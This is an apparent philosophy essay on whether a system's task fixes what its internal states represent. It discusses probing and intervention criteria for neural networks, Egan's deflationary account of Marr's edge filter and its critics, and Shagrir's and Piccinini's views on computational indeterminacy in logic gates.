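# How the Task a System Performs Limits What Its Internal States Can Be Said to Represent

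## States, contents and tasks: the ideas the argument needs

Researchers in neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence often explain what a system does by saying what its internal states represent. A neuroscientist says that a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge, and a machine-learning researcher says that a pattern inside a language model represents whether a sentence is true. These fields share the word "representation", but Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, find little agreement about its meaning. One way to check such a claim is to look at the system's task. If an animal has to find food, or a network has to tell photographs of cats from photographs of cars, one might infer that its internal states represent whatever it must keep track of to succeed. Philosophers disagree about how much this inference can establish.

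### A unit that responds to edges

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The list of a layer's activations for one input is an activation vector. A layer of 500 units gives a vector of 500 numbers, which is a point in a 500-dimensional space.

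Suppose a network sorts photographs, and one hidden unit near the input has an activation that is high when a certain small patch of the photograph contains a vertical edge and low otherwise. This is a realistic case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in 2014 visualised what the image network AlexNet had learned, and found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Now suppose someone says that our unit represents edges.

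The *vehicle* in that claim is the physical or mathematical state that does the representing, here the unit's activation. The *content* is what the state represents, here that the patch contains an edge. Machine-learning researchers often fail to distinguish the two. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that "feature" sometimes means a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The difference matters because only the vehicle affects what the network computes. The next layer multiplies the unit's activation by further weights, and the result is the same whatever anybody takes the activation to mean. The content sets the standard for whether the unit's activity is accurate. If the unit represents an edge in the patch, its activity is accurate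 when there is an edge there, and the unit *misrepresents* the patch when there is none.

A vehicle can span several units. Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that a human would see as unrelated. This is why researchers now also look for directions and other shapes in the space of activations.

"Representation" also has a much weaker sense, in which every intermediate activation in a network represents the input simply because it lies between input and output. The edge unit trivially represents edges in that sense. An argument is needed only for the stronger claim that it represents edges in a sense that could explain the network's successes and mistakes.

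### Why correlation is not enough

So far the evidence about the unit is a correlation, and information theory has a standard measure for that. The entropy H(X) of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the value of Y. The mutual information between them is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

If half of all patches contain an edge, the uncertainty about whether a given patch has one is 1 bit. If the unit is active exactly when there is an edge, knowing its activation removes all that uncertainty, so the unit carries 1 bit of information about edges. Smoke carries information about fire in the same sense.

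One problem with equating representation with carrying information is that any state correlates with many things at once. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "simple cells" of the visual cortex, which respond to a brighter strip next to a darker one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and small elements of visual texture. If carrying information were enough, the cell would represent all of these. Some of the candidates are *proximal*, or near to the system, like the pattern of light on the retina, while others are *distal*, or further out in the world, like the boundary of a table. (On the output side, a muscle movement is proximal and getting fed is distal.) Another problem is that mutual information is symmetric. The edge carries as much information about the cell as the cell does about the edge,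 but we wouldn't say that the edge represents the cell.

The other difficulty is accounting for error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes up an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state occurs in response to dogs and also, in poor light, to the occasional horse. We would like to call the response to the horse a mistake, but the state correlates best with the mixed category "dog, or horse in poor light", and it is never mistaken about that category. Baker and colleagues add a case in which errors appear and disappear while the amount of information stays the same. A person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image will at first reach to the left for things on the right. Their visual states still carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so a measure of information cannot show that those states are wrong. Stricter definitions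 of information do not help. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if that thing is true, and as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes, identifying representation with this kind of information rules out misrepresentation.

Most philosophers add a condition on how the rest of the system uses the state. A *consumer* is a later part of the system that uses the state as input. For the edge unit, the consumers are the layers above; for a state in an animal's visual system, they include the circuits that move its limbs. Use bears on two questions that the philosopher William Ramsey distinguishes and that Ward (2026) sets out in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. The first is what makes a state work as a representation at all, and the second is what gives a representation the content it has. The immune system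 reacts reliably to infections, yet we do not ordinarily say that its job is to represent them. Ramsey worries that a unit that merely responds to edges might not have the job of representing them either.

### Three things called the task

Considering how a system uses a state raises the question of what it uses the state for, and the word "task" causes a good deal of confusion here because it has several meanings. It can mean the input-output function, which specifies the output the system gives for each input. It can mean the outcome in the world that the system is there to produce. For a system that learns, it can also mean the training objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the weights to lower or raise.

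An old-fashioned thermostat illustrates the difference between function and outcome. A metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch when its temperature falls below 20 degrees. The function runs from the temperature of the strip to "heating on" or "heating off", and the outcome is a warm room. There is no training objective, since nobody trained the thermostat. If a lamp under the thermostat keeps the strip at 24 degrees while the room is at 15, the device still computes its function correctly, but the heating stays off and the room stays cold. The strip has misrepresented something if its content is the temperature of the room, which is the distal candidate, but not if its content is its own temperature. Whether we call the function or the outcome the task therefore already affects which content we assign to the strip.

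A spam filter's task can mean its function, its training objective or its intended outcome. The function maps the text of a message to a score, and the mail program moves high-scoring messages to the junk folder. The training objective is to reduce the average mismatch between these scores and the marks that users left on an archive of old messages. The intended outcome is that people see the mail they want and not the rest. But users also click "spam" on newsletters that they signed up for and then tired of, so a filter that predicts those clicks well does well on the objective and hides newsletters from people who want them. When spammers change their wording, the function and its performance on the archive stay the same, while the outcome gets worse. Two filters can also match the archive equally well and still differ on other messages, so the objective does not determine the function.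 Suppose a state inside the filter becomes active at the word "unsubscribe". One could say that it represents the word, mail that people tend to mark as spam, or unwanted mail, depending on whether the task is taken to be the function, the objective or the outcome.

Once we have said which of the three we mean, we can still describe it more broadly or more narrowly. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to get through the maze, but it may matter a lot if the task is to find food, because the rat could climb a rough wall. Even a complete description of the input-output function leaves open how the system computes it, because many different algorithms can give the same outputs. Williams and colleagues treat this as a common motive for looking inside networks.

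### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into something that an experimenter can test. Her setting is a system performing a task, where a task is a set of inputs together with a "goodness measure" that ranks outputs as better or worse. This is an input-output description with a standard of success attached, and the investigator stipulates it. She cuts the network at some layer. The upstream part turns each input into an activation vector, and the downstream part, which is the consumer, turns the vector into an output. The pattern of activations across all the inputs represents a property if it meets three criteria:

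- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent the property for some input.

She illustrates them with an invented case. BERT, a language model from 2018, has the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room," and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb.

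To test for Information, the researcher trains a *probe*, a small separate classifier that takes activation vectors as input and predicts a property, in this case whether a word is a noun or a verb. The researcher then tries it on examples that it has not met before. If Z is the property and h the activation vector, the probe's expected prediction error L (its cross-entropy loss) can never be smaller than H(Z | h), and so

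I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

A sufficiently accurate probe therefore guarantees that the information is there. It does not show that anything downstream draws on it.

To test for Use, the researcher needs an *intervention on activations*, which means stopping the computation at the chosen layer, altering the vector, and letting the rest of the network run on the altered version. Harding's "ablate" intervention makes probes for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the way we would expect from losing that information, the system was using it. Suppose that a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". Removing the information about number (singular or plural) should move the split towards 50–50. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", it may do worse on the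 task, but this is not evidence that it was using information about number.

There is a corresponding test for misrepresentation. The researcher shifts the vector until the probes decode the true label, which is "noun" for "waltzes". If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original vector had misrepresented the word. The goodness measure makes the new output an improvement and therefore the old state an error, so the same state may not be an error under a different task.

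Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a full definition, and acknowledges how far real experiments fall short of them. Nobody can train every probe that might mimic how the downstream layers read a vector, or hold fixed every other property the vector carries information about, so evidence that a state represents something comes in degrees.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps conditions much like Information and Use but objects to the rest. Yetman argues that tying representation to a single task loses explanatory power. A map of Toronto, for example, helps its owner travel between any two places in the city, not just on one trip. Yetman also objects to Misrepresentation, because inaccuracy does not by itself explain failure. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will still serve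 a driver who never leaves the highways. I think the objection about single tasks is stronger.

Harding requires only that error be possible, and she already grants that an incorrect state will not always damage performance. Yetman still uses something very like a task, though a broader one, to decide which of the many correlations count. The Toronto map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but Yetman denies that it represents them, because nothing its owner does with it involves ink.

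### What is computed and what is represented

The main philosophical positions divide over two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what a system computes, meaning which mathematical or logical function its states carry out. The second is what those states represent. For the edge unit, the answer to the first might be a weighted sum of pixel values, and the answer to the second might be an edge.

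Two of the positions are about what is represented. Frances Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, defends a *deflationary* account, on which the vehicles are real but contents such as "edge" are a gloss, an informal description that theorists add for their own purposes. *Task-based realists* hold that content is partly fixed by the role a state plays in achieving outcomes that selection, learning or design has stabilised. The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls these outcomes task functions. Task-based realists therefore deny that content simply comes from our interpretations, and Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, contrasts this tenet with Egan's view.

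The other two are about what a system computes. Gualtiero Piccinini (2018), in *Physical Computation*, gives a *mechanistic* account, on which a system's functional organisation determines what it computes. A system can then compute without representing anything, and what its states represent, if anything, is a separate question. Oron Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, takes a *semantic* view, on which what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. To say what the system computes, we therefore have to know something about what its states represent.

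Some of these positions are compatible because they answer different questions. For example, a philosopher can be a mechanist about what the edge unit computes and a realist about what it represents.

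## An edge filter in early vision and the deflationary account

Frances Egan's main example is a simple filter that David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT, proposed as an early stage of human sight. It resembles the edge unit in a neural network, but we know what it computes because Marr wrote down the formula. If a system's task can ever settle what its states represent, it should do so for this filter.

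### Smoothing, differentiating and looking for sign changes

The brightness of an image changes at many scales, from the outline of a house to the grain of its bricks. Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, therefore first blur the image to remove changes finer than a chosen scale. They then look for places where the brightness changes sharply. At such a place, the first derivative of brightness (how fast it changes from point to point) peaks and the second derivative passes through zero, which they call a zero-crossing.

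We can see how this works with a single row of six points, with these brightness values:

10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50

For separate points, the counterpart of the second derivative is the second difference. If a point has brightness b and its left and right neighbours have brightness a and c, the second difference is

a − 2b + c

The two end points lack a neighbour, which leaves four:

- second point: 10 − 20 + 10 = 0
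- third point: 10 − 20 + 50 = 40
- fourth point: 10 − 100 + 50 = −40
- fifth point: 50 − 100 + 50 = 0

The sign changes between the third and fourth points, which is where the step is.

This row was clean enough to need no smoothing, but a finely textured surface might give 10, 12, 10, 12, 10, 12. Its second differences are −4, 4, −4, 4, so the sign changes from each one to the next. Smoothing can replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Every inner point then becomes 11, and the sign changes among them disappear. The same averaging turns our step into 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50 (if the brightness stays constant beyond both ends). The step is now a slope, but its second differences are 10, 10, −10, −10, so the sign still changes in the same place.

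In a two-dimensional image, the weights for the averaging follow a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, G, whose width sets the scale. Marr and Hildreth chose it because it offers the best compromise between two aims, restricting the range of scales and averaging only over nearby points. For the second derivative they use the Laplacian, ∇², which adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. It treats all orientations alike, so one filter can do the work of several. The whole operation on an image I is

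∇²G ∗ I

where ∗ stands for convolution, which means sliding a set of weights across the image and taking the weighted sum at each point. The usual name for this filter is the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

### The same numbers from a shadow or a sound

This arithmetic is the same wherever the six numbers came from. The brightness might jump from 10 to 50 because a dark table ends and a pale floor begins, because the paint on a wall changes colour, or because a shadow falls across a wall of one colour. Marr and Hildreth list all of these among the causes of brightness changes.

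Marr and Hildreth combine evidence by running the filter at several widths. They assume a single physical cause when the zero-crossings from neighbouring widths agree in position and orientation. But that cause may be a change in illumination or depth, so a crisp shadow can pass this test as easily as the edge of a table. The University of Edinburgh's guide to the method, *Zero Crossing Detector*, recommends thinking of it as a feature detector, not specifically an edge detector, because zero-crossings also occur in places that are hard to associate with edges.

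The numbers could also be the loudness of a sound at six successive moments, in which case the same sign change marks the moment when the sound suddenly gets louder. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, finds it plausible that every sense contains such a filter.

We therefore cannot tell from the input-output function whether the filter's output represents an edge, a shadow or a noise. A different sense of "task" might help. Egan uses the word both for the mathematical function that a device computes and for the "cognitive task" that the device contributes to, which for vision is seeing what is where in the surroundings. From here on, "task" will mean the cognitive task, which is an outcome in the world.

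### Two mappings and a gloss

A physical system contains voltages and firing cells, not numbers, so we need to explain what it means for one to compute a function. Egan explains this with two mappings in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. The *realisation function*, f_R, groups physical states into vehicles. The *interpretation function*, f_I, assigns contents, in this case numbers, to the vehicles.

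Suppose the filter's output cell fires 50 times a second at rest. The realisation function might group all firing patterns with the same rate into one vehicle, regardless of exact spike timing. The interpretation function might map 90 spikes a second to 40, and 10 spikes a second to −40. The system computes the second difference if three input states that map to a, b and c always cause the output cell to enter a state that maps to a − 2b + c.

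These numbers are the *mathematical contents* of the states. They would stay the same if we moved the filter from the eye to the ear, or to a planet where light behaves differently. Egan values this generality because it lets theorists use what they already know about a function. Her other example is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's model of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor can use the same subtraction to find his course to a buried treasure if he knows where his ship and the treasure are relative to his home port.

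However, such a general description does not explain how anyone sees. To explain this, the theorist has to add facts about the normal environment, which Egan calls the *ecological component* of the theory. In our world, sharp changes in brightness that line up at several scales usually come from physically significant boundaries. An animal whose behaviour depends on the filter's output will therefore tend to respond to those boundaries.

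Egan holds that the function, the algorithm, the vehicles with their causal roles, and these ecological facts make up the "theory proper". Together they are enough to explain why the animal succeeds and why it occasionally fails. The theorist never has to say that a state represents an edge. That statement belongs to the gloss, and Egan calls the content the gloss assigns *cognitive content*, to distinguish it from the numbers.

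The gloss is still useful because it connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to understand and helps people keep track of what happens at each stage of processing. Early in a research project, it can also stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

It also lets us talk about mistakes. In dim light an animal may take a shadow for the edge of an object, even though the filter has correctly computed its usual function. Egan says that we attribute misrepresentation to the filter because, on this occasion, computing that function was not enough for the animal to see what is where. A damaged cell that gave 30 when the correct second difference was 40 would be making a mathematical mistake instead.

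In her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan extends this treatment to mental representation in general. Egan, in her *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, summarises it in three claims:

- Treating a state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about.
- Content is not an essential property of a mental state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
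- People always attribute content for some practical purpose.

The filter illustrates all three points. Its output has both distal and proximal causes, and no single causal link stands out as the one that makes it a representation. A hearing system could have used the same states. We say they represent edges because we want to understand vision.

### What the task does in Egan's account

The theorist starts by assuming that people see what is where and asks how they do it, so the task defines what is to be explained. The task also narrows the possible glosses. A theorist of vision looks for properties that can affect the pattern of light, which rules out sounds but not surfaces or shadows. The task also sets the standard by which a response to a shadow counts as a mistake.

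A theorist still cannot choose just any gloss that seems convenient. As Egan points out, we could interpret a system's states as share prices only if those states tracked the stock market. The system must also use the states in ways that help it with the task.

Even so, several candidates remain. We might say that the filter's output represents a discontinuity in the image, the edge of an object, or any change in depth, surface orientation, lighting or reflectance. Egan thinks the choice depends on what we want to explain. "Edge" is better if the question is how the animal finds its way around. "Discontinuity in the image" may be better if the external causes are too varied to be helpful, or if we are interested in one stage of the processing.

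Egan supports this with a thought experiment about a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states correlate with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate of Visua correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows there helps creatures see what is where. A textbook for both planets has to describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. This term is as scientifically respectable as "edge", but readers on Earth find the new edition hard to use. Egan concludes that we prefer "edge" because it lets us answer our local questions.

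In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book, Orlandi (2026) objects that our inability to say exactly what a state represents doesn't imply that it represents nothing, or that its content depends on our interests. Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she treats a visual filter and an auditory one as having the same kind of states. The same mechanism can serve different purposes, as an aneroid barometer can be used as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and a realist may want to classify its states by what they are for in the larger system.

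A realist can answer the story of the two planets in the same way, by saying that Visua represents edges and its duplicate represents shadows because different things have made the two mechanisms useful. Content then depends on the environment, but not on the readers of textbooks. The realist has more trouble choosing between an edge and a discontinuity in the image within a single environment, where the animal benefits from responding to both. Egan presses a similar point against Nicholas Shea's account of task functions. In his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea reports that she believes the account contains a pragmatic element he has not recognised.

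### Whether the numbers are any more definite

If "edge" belongs to the gloss partly because nothing singles it out, the same question arises for the mathematical contents. Facchin argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that nothing singles them out either. The vehicles in a device that adds two numbers from 1 to 9 also fit a function from pairs of US presidents to presidents. Since 7 plus 9 is 16, this function maps the seventh president (Jackson) and the ninth (Harrison) to the sixteenth (Lincoln).

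Another of Facchin's devices has two states, and for each input it gives the other one as output. We can read this as logical negation, which turns true into false and false into true. But even if we settle on negation, we still don't know which state stands for "true". (Facchin also uses a gate that fits both AND and OR, the kind of circuit from which Oron Shagrir develops a challenge to Egan.)

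The edge filter has the same problem. Multiplying all six brightness values by −1 also multiplies the second differences by −1, giving 0, −40, 40, 0. An interpretation on which the first input state stands for −10 therefore fits the filter just as well as one on which it stands for 10. Multiplying everything by 3 gives another interpretation that fits equally well. The filter computes the second difference on all these interpretations, but its states have different mathematical contents on each.

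Facchin considers this a serious problem because mathematical contents are part of the theory proper. Egan can let our interests determine the content "edge" because she keeps it outside the theory, but she cannot treat the numbers this way. The account may also be circular. If a system computes a function because its states represent numbers, those states cannot also represent numbers because the system computes the function.

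Egan's work already contained some material for a reply. Egan wrote in 2014 that even mathematical content has a practical rationale, because theorists choose from a toolbox of functions they already understand, which includes addition but not the function on presidents. She has put the point in different ways. In slides from a talk, Egan (2018) recommended being "straightforwardly realist" about mathematical contents, whereas in her recent precis she sees little point in asking whether the structures in the reaching model really represent specific vectors, as long as the mathematics captures the system's causal organisation.

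The book compares this to measurement. As Orlandi explains the comparison, an object that weighs seven grams has a certain mass but no meaningful relationship with the number seven. If mathematical content works the same way, multiplying the filter's numbers by 3 is like changing the unit of weight, and the indeterminacy is harmless. But Orlandi then wonders whether mathematical content should be called content at all.

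In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Michael Kirchhoff argues that the brain does not compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian, because that function assumes a continuous, noiseless image, an infinite domain and unlimited precision, and neurons provide none of these. In the discussion that followed, Egan answered that every mathematical description of a physical device is an idealisation, including the claim that a pocket calculator adds. She asked what else computing a function could be, beyond having a causal organisation that we can interpret as computing it.

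This also lets her avoid Facchin's circle, because the causal organisation comes first and we use the numbers to describe it. It brings her closer to Piccinini's mechanistic account.

Facchin's other argument is that some explanations need cognitive content as well. His example is the *adversarial image*, a picture altered so slightly, sometimes by a single pixel, that people don't notice the change, but an image-recognition network confidently mislabels it. Another network will often give the image the same wrong label, even though the two networks have different weights and so different internal values. Facchin infers that the mathematical contents cannot explain the shared mistake. He notes that the explanations researchers offer refer to things in the world. For example, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that networks rely on features that do help predict the right label but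 do not survive small alterations.

This is a good reason to look beyond the numbers inside a network, but not necessarily to bring in content. A certain pattern of pixels predicts the label "cat". This is a statistical fact about pictures and labels, and such facts belong in Egan's ecological component. Facchin doubts that appealing to them will help, because the same alterations still seem to work when the training images are changed. But two collections of photographs can have no pictures in common and still share the regularities that the networks trained on them have learned.

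### Whether anyone could find the vehicles without content

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think that Egan's combination of realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content is unstable, because neuroscientists need content in order to find the vehicles. To find Marr's filter in a monkey's brain, we might show the monkey edges at different angles and look for activity that varies with the angle. We might begin with the firing rate of a single cell, discover that the timing of its spikes is more informative, and later conclude that only a whole group of cells represents the angle. At every stage, our idea of what the activity represents affects what we count as the vehicle. Mace and Roskies therefore think it is arbitrary to put vehicles inside the theory and content outside it. They suspect that the view will collapse into either pragmatism about both or realism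 about both.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan distinguishes content from the variables that experimenters manipulate. The angle of the edge on the screen is an experimental variable, and its causal relation to the cell's firing is part of the theory proper. She and the realist disagree about whether such variables determine content on their own or only in combination with the theorist's goals, and she complains that Mace and Roskies do not discuss this. She accepts that a provisional content can guide the search for a vehicle, but denies that this makes the content an essential property of the vehicle once someone has found it.

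Egan's distinction is sound. We can report that a cell fires fastest when an edge is at 30 degrees without saying when its firing is accurate. But Mace and Roskies are right that the vehicles are not already marked out in nature. By Egan's own definition, the realisation function isolates the causal structure relevant to a given cognitive capacity, so two laboratories that study different capacities might divide the same tissue into different vehicles. Both divisions would have to fit the causal facts, so this is still a kind of realism, but the task helps to select the vehicles as well as the gloss.

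### Face cells that compute the same kind of function

Heemskerk agrees with Egan that content belongs to the theory proper only if scientists use it to tell one kind of state from another and something other than their convenience determines it. He argues that a 2017 study of macaque monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao satisfies both conditions.

Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers. Twenty-five captured its shape, based on the positions of landmarks such as the hairline and the eyes, and 25 captured its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. Each face cell acted as if it were taking the dot product of this list, x, with a list of weights, w, that was particular to the cell:

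w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

Some cells responded mainly to the shape numbers and others mainly to the appearance numbers. Heemskerk argues that the two kinds differ in what they encode, not in their mathematics or location, since both compute a dot product and both occur in the same areas.

One reply is that "dot product" names a family of functions. If a face is described by just two numbers, 2 for shape and 5 for appearance, a cell with weights 3 and 0 gives 6, while a cell with weights 0 and 3 gives 15. The two cells therefore compute different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and answers that no mathematical principle explains why a cell has the weights it has. To understand what the cell contributes to recognising faces, we have to mention the aspect of the face it responds to.

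That is true, but Egan never expected the mathematics to explain this by itself. When certain inputs correlate with the shape of a face, that is a fact about how inner states relate to the environment, and she already includes such facts in the ecological component of the theory.

Heemskerk's more important argument is that correlations with the environment are too plentiful to determine what a state represents. Faces usually come with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising a face. He therefore adds two constraints, one on what the earlier stages of the system can discriminate and one on what its later stages can decode. If a neuron fired 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but every later neuron treated any rate above 50 as 50, an experimenter recording from the neuron could tell the colours apart but the rest of the brain could not. These limits come from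 the system itself, not from how a scientist wants to present the results.

Heemskerk applies the same standard to his own example. He concedes that "face" is only a gloss, because the study gives a technical definition of shape but not of a face. He also acknowledges that further tests are needed to establish that the monkey's brain can decode what the researchers decoded.

Heemskerk's constraints make some attributions of content better than others for reasons that don't depend on our interests. It is less clear that they make content essential, in the sense that a change in content must change the system. He imagines that the cells come to carry information about sound instead of shape, and says that face recognition would then either fail or work differently. But the cells would need input from receptors sensitive to sound, so he has changed the mechanism as well as the content. In the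 story of Visua, the gloss changes from "edge" to "shadow" while the mechanism and its performance stay the same, so by Heemskerk's test the difference between those two contents would not be essential.

### A capacity already described in terms of content

Seeing what is where already seems to involve content, since it requires getting the layout of the surroundings right. A reader named Wolfgang raised this point in the discussion of Egan's precis. He argued that if the theorist starts from a capacity described this way, content comes first and cannot be a gloss added afterwards. Even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation, so the theorist's interests shape the whole theory.

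Egan agrees that theorists begin with a capacity described in terms of content, but denies that they must explain it in those terms. Elsewhere, Egan compares an explanation that doesn't use them to biochemistry, which explains life through molecular processes rather than a vital force. People may feel that such an explanation leaves out what they wanted to understand, and the gloss is meant to reconnect the two.

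Her reply is most convincing when we can describe success without mentioning content, as we often can for the edge filter. The animal walks around the rock or bumps into it, and the hand closes on the cup or misses. The reply is less convincing when success consists in being right, as when someone reports that the table ends there. The function and the ecological facts may explain why the person says this, but we would also like to know what makes the report true or false. The book's answer is to treat the contents of beliefs as a gloss too. Orlandi objects that we then need to explain why attributing a belief that it is raining picks out the state that leads people to behave as if it were raining. A realist can explain this by saying that the state represents rain.

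Describing success without mentioning content also helps the task-based realist. Egan accepts that the filter has a state that correlates with edges, that later stages use this state, and that the animal gets around safely as a result. The realist thinks that representing an edge consists in these facts, whereas Egan thinks they leave "edge" and "discontinuity in the image" as equally good descriptions of what the state represents until somebody asks a particular question about the animal.

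## A circuit that can be read as AND or as OR, and the mechanistic account

Egan and the realists disagree about whether the edge filter's output represents an edge, but they largely agree about what the filter computes, which is a second difference whichever numbers we assign to its states. Oron Shagrir has described a circuit for which the function itself is in doubt, because several computational descriptions fit the circuit equally well. This is called *computational indeterminacy*.

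In most of this section, "task" means the input-output function. Outcomes in the world, such as getting fed, are treated as *distal functions*, the more remote effects that a system is supposed to have.

### Swapping the labels

AND and OR each take two inputs, which can be 0 or 1. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gives 0 only if both inputs are 0. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, discusses a gate that puts out 5 volts if both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for 1, which makes this an AND gate. But nothing in the gate requires the convention, and if 5 volts stands for 0 instead, the same gate computes OR:

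| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | 5 V as 1 (AND) | 5 V as 0 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Piccinini regards the circuit's two readings as harmless, because the labels we give the voltages do not affect how the gate works. He thinks the real difficulty is deciding which physical states to group together.

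### Grouping the voltages

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, shows how this difficulty arises in a circuit with three voltage levels. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium in every other case. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, give a version in which low is 1–2 volts, medium is 3–4 and high is 5–6. To read the circuit as a two-valued gate, we have to put the medium level with one of its neighbours:

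| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Medium with high (OR) | Medium with low (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low | medium | medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low | high | medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| medium | low | medium | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| medium | medium | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| medium | high | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high | low | medium | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
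| high | medium | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both readings follow the engineers' convention of labelling the higher range 1, but they differ over whether the medium level counts as 0 or 1. Fresco and colleagues call this *abstract indeterminacy*, and they call the question of which range to label 1 *interpretative indeterminacy*. The same device can have both. If we group medium with low, we get AND, but we can still swap the labels 0 and 1 and get OR.

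Shagrir's claim is much weaker than that of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that with enough freedom in the mapping, almost any object implements almost any program. Both of Shagrir's readings use the same physical property, group neighbouring ranges of it, and are consistent with how the inputs cause the output. He doesn't think that every physical system allows two such readings.

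He does show that the problem can spread to larger machines. Suppose a second circuit's output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. This circuit computes XOR ("exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1) if we read medium as 0, and OR if we read medium as 1. When both circuits receive the same two high inputs, the first puts out high and the second puts out medium. With medium as 0, we read this as 10, which is two in binary, and the machine has added 1 and 1. With medium as 1, we read it as 11, and the machine is just a pair of OR gates.

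### The mechanistic account and the maximal task

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, we learn what a system computes by finding out how its parts work together and what they are for. A *mechanism* consists of parts whose organised interactions produce some phenomenon. Fuentes explains in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms* that a computing system, on this account, is a mechanism with the *teleofunction* of processing vehicles according to a rule. A teleofunction is an effect that a part is supposed to have, and Piccinini's test is whether the effect regularly contributes to a goal of organisms, such as survival. A heart's teleofunction is to pump blood, not to make noise, because only the pumping contributes to such a goal.

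The mechanism must also be *medium-independent*, meaning that the rule can't depend on what the vehicles are made of. A mousetrap fails this condition because, although people build mousetraps from springs, cages or covered holes, every one has to catch a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another meets it, because the device could work with voltages, gears or anything else that can vary in enough ways.

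The requirement of a teleofunction excludes the weather, which we can model on a computer but which isn't supposed to do anything. It also explains how a system can *miscompute*. A gate that puts out the wrong voltage is malfunctioning, like a heart that pumps irregularly. We can say all this without mentioning content. Piccinini, in *Computation without Representation*, accepts that people can interpret computations but denies that the interpretation helps determine which computations they are.

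Piccinini allows a system's surroundings to affect what it computes, because what a part does depends on what it is connected to. But he thinks only the nearby surroundings matter. For a nervous system, the relevant context "only reaches sensory receptors and muscle fibers". For Shagrir's circuit, it reaches the robotic arm that the circuit drives.

The arm's movement sometimes settles whether the circuit computes AND or OR. If the arm stays still when the output is low or medium and swings when the output is high, then low and medium have the same effect, and Shagrir agrees that this gives us a reason to choose AND without mentioning content. But the arm may also have a middle position. In the version that Fresco and colleagues describe, a low output leaves the arm below 45 degrees, a medium output takes it to between 45 and 90, and a high output takes it past 90. The circuit computes OR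 if we count the middle position as a movement and AND if we don't, so we still have to decide how to group the angles, just as we had to decide how to group the voltages.

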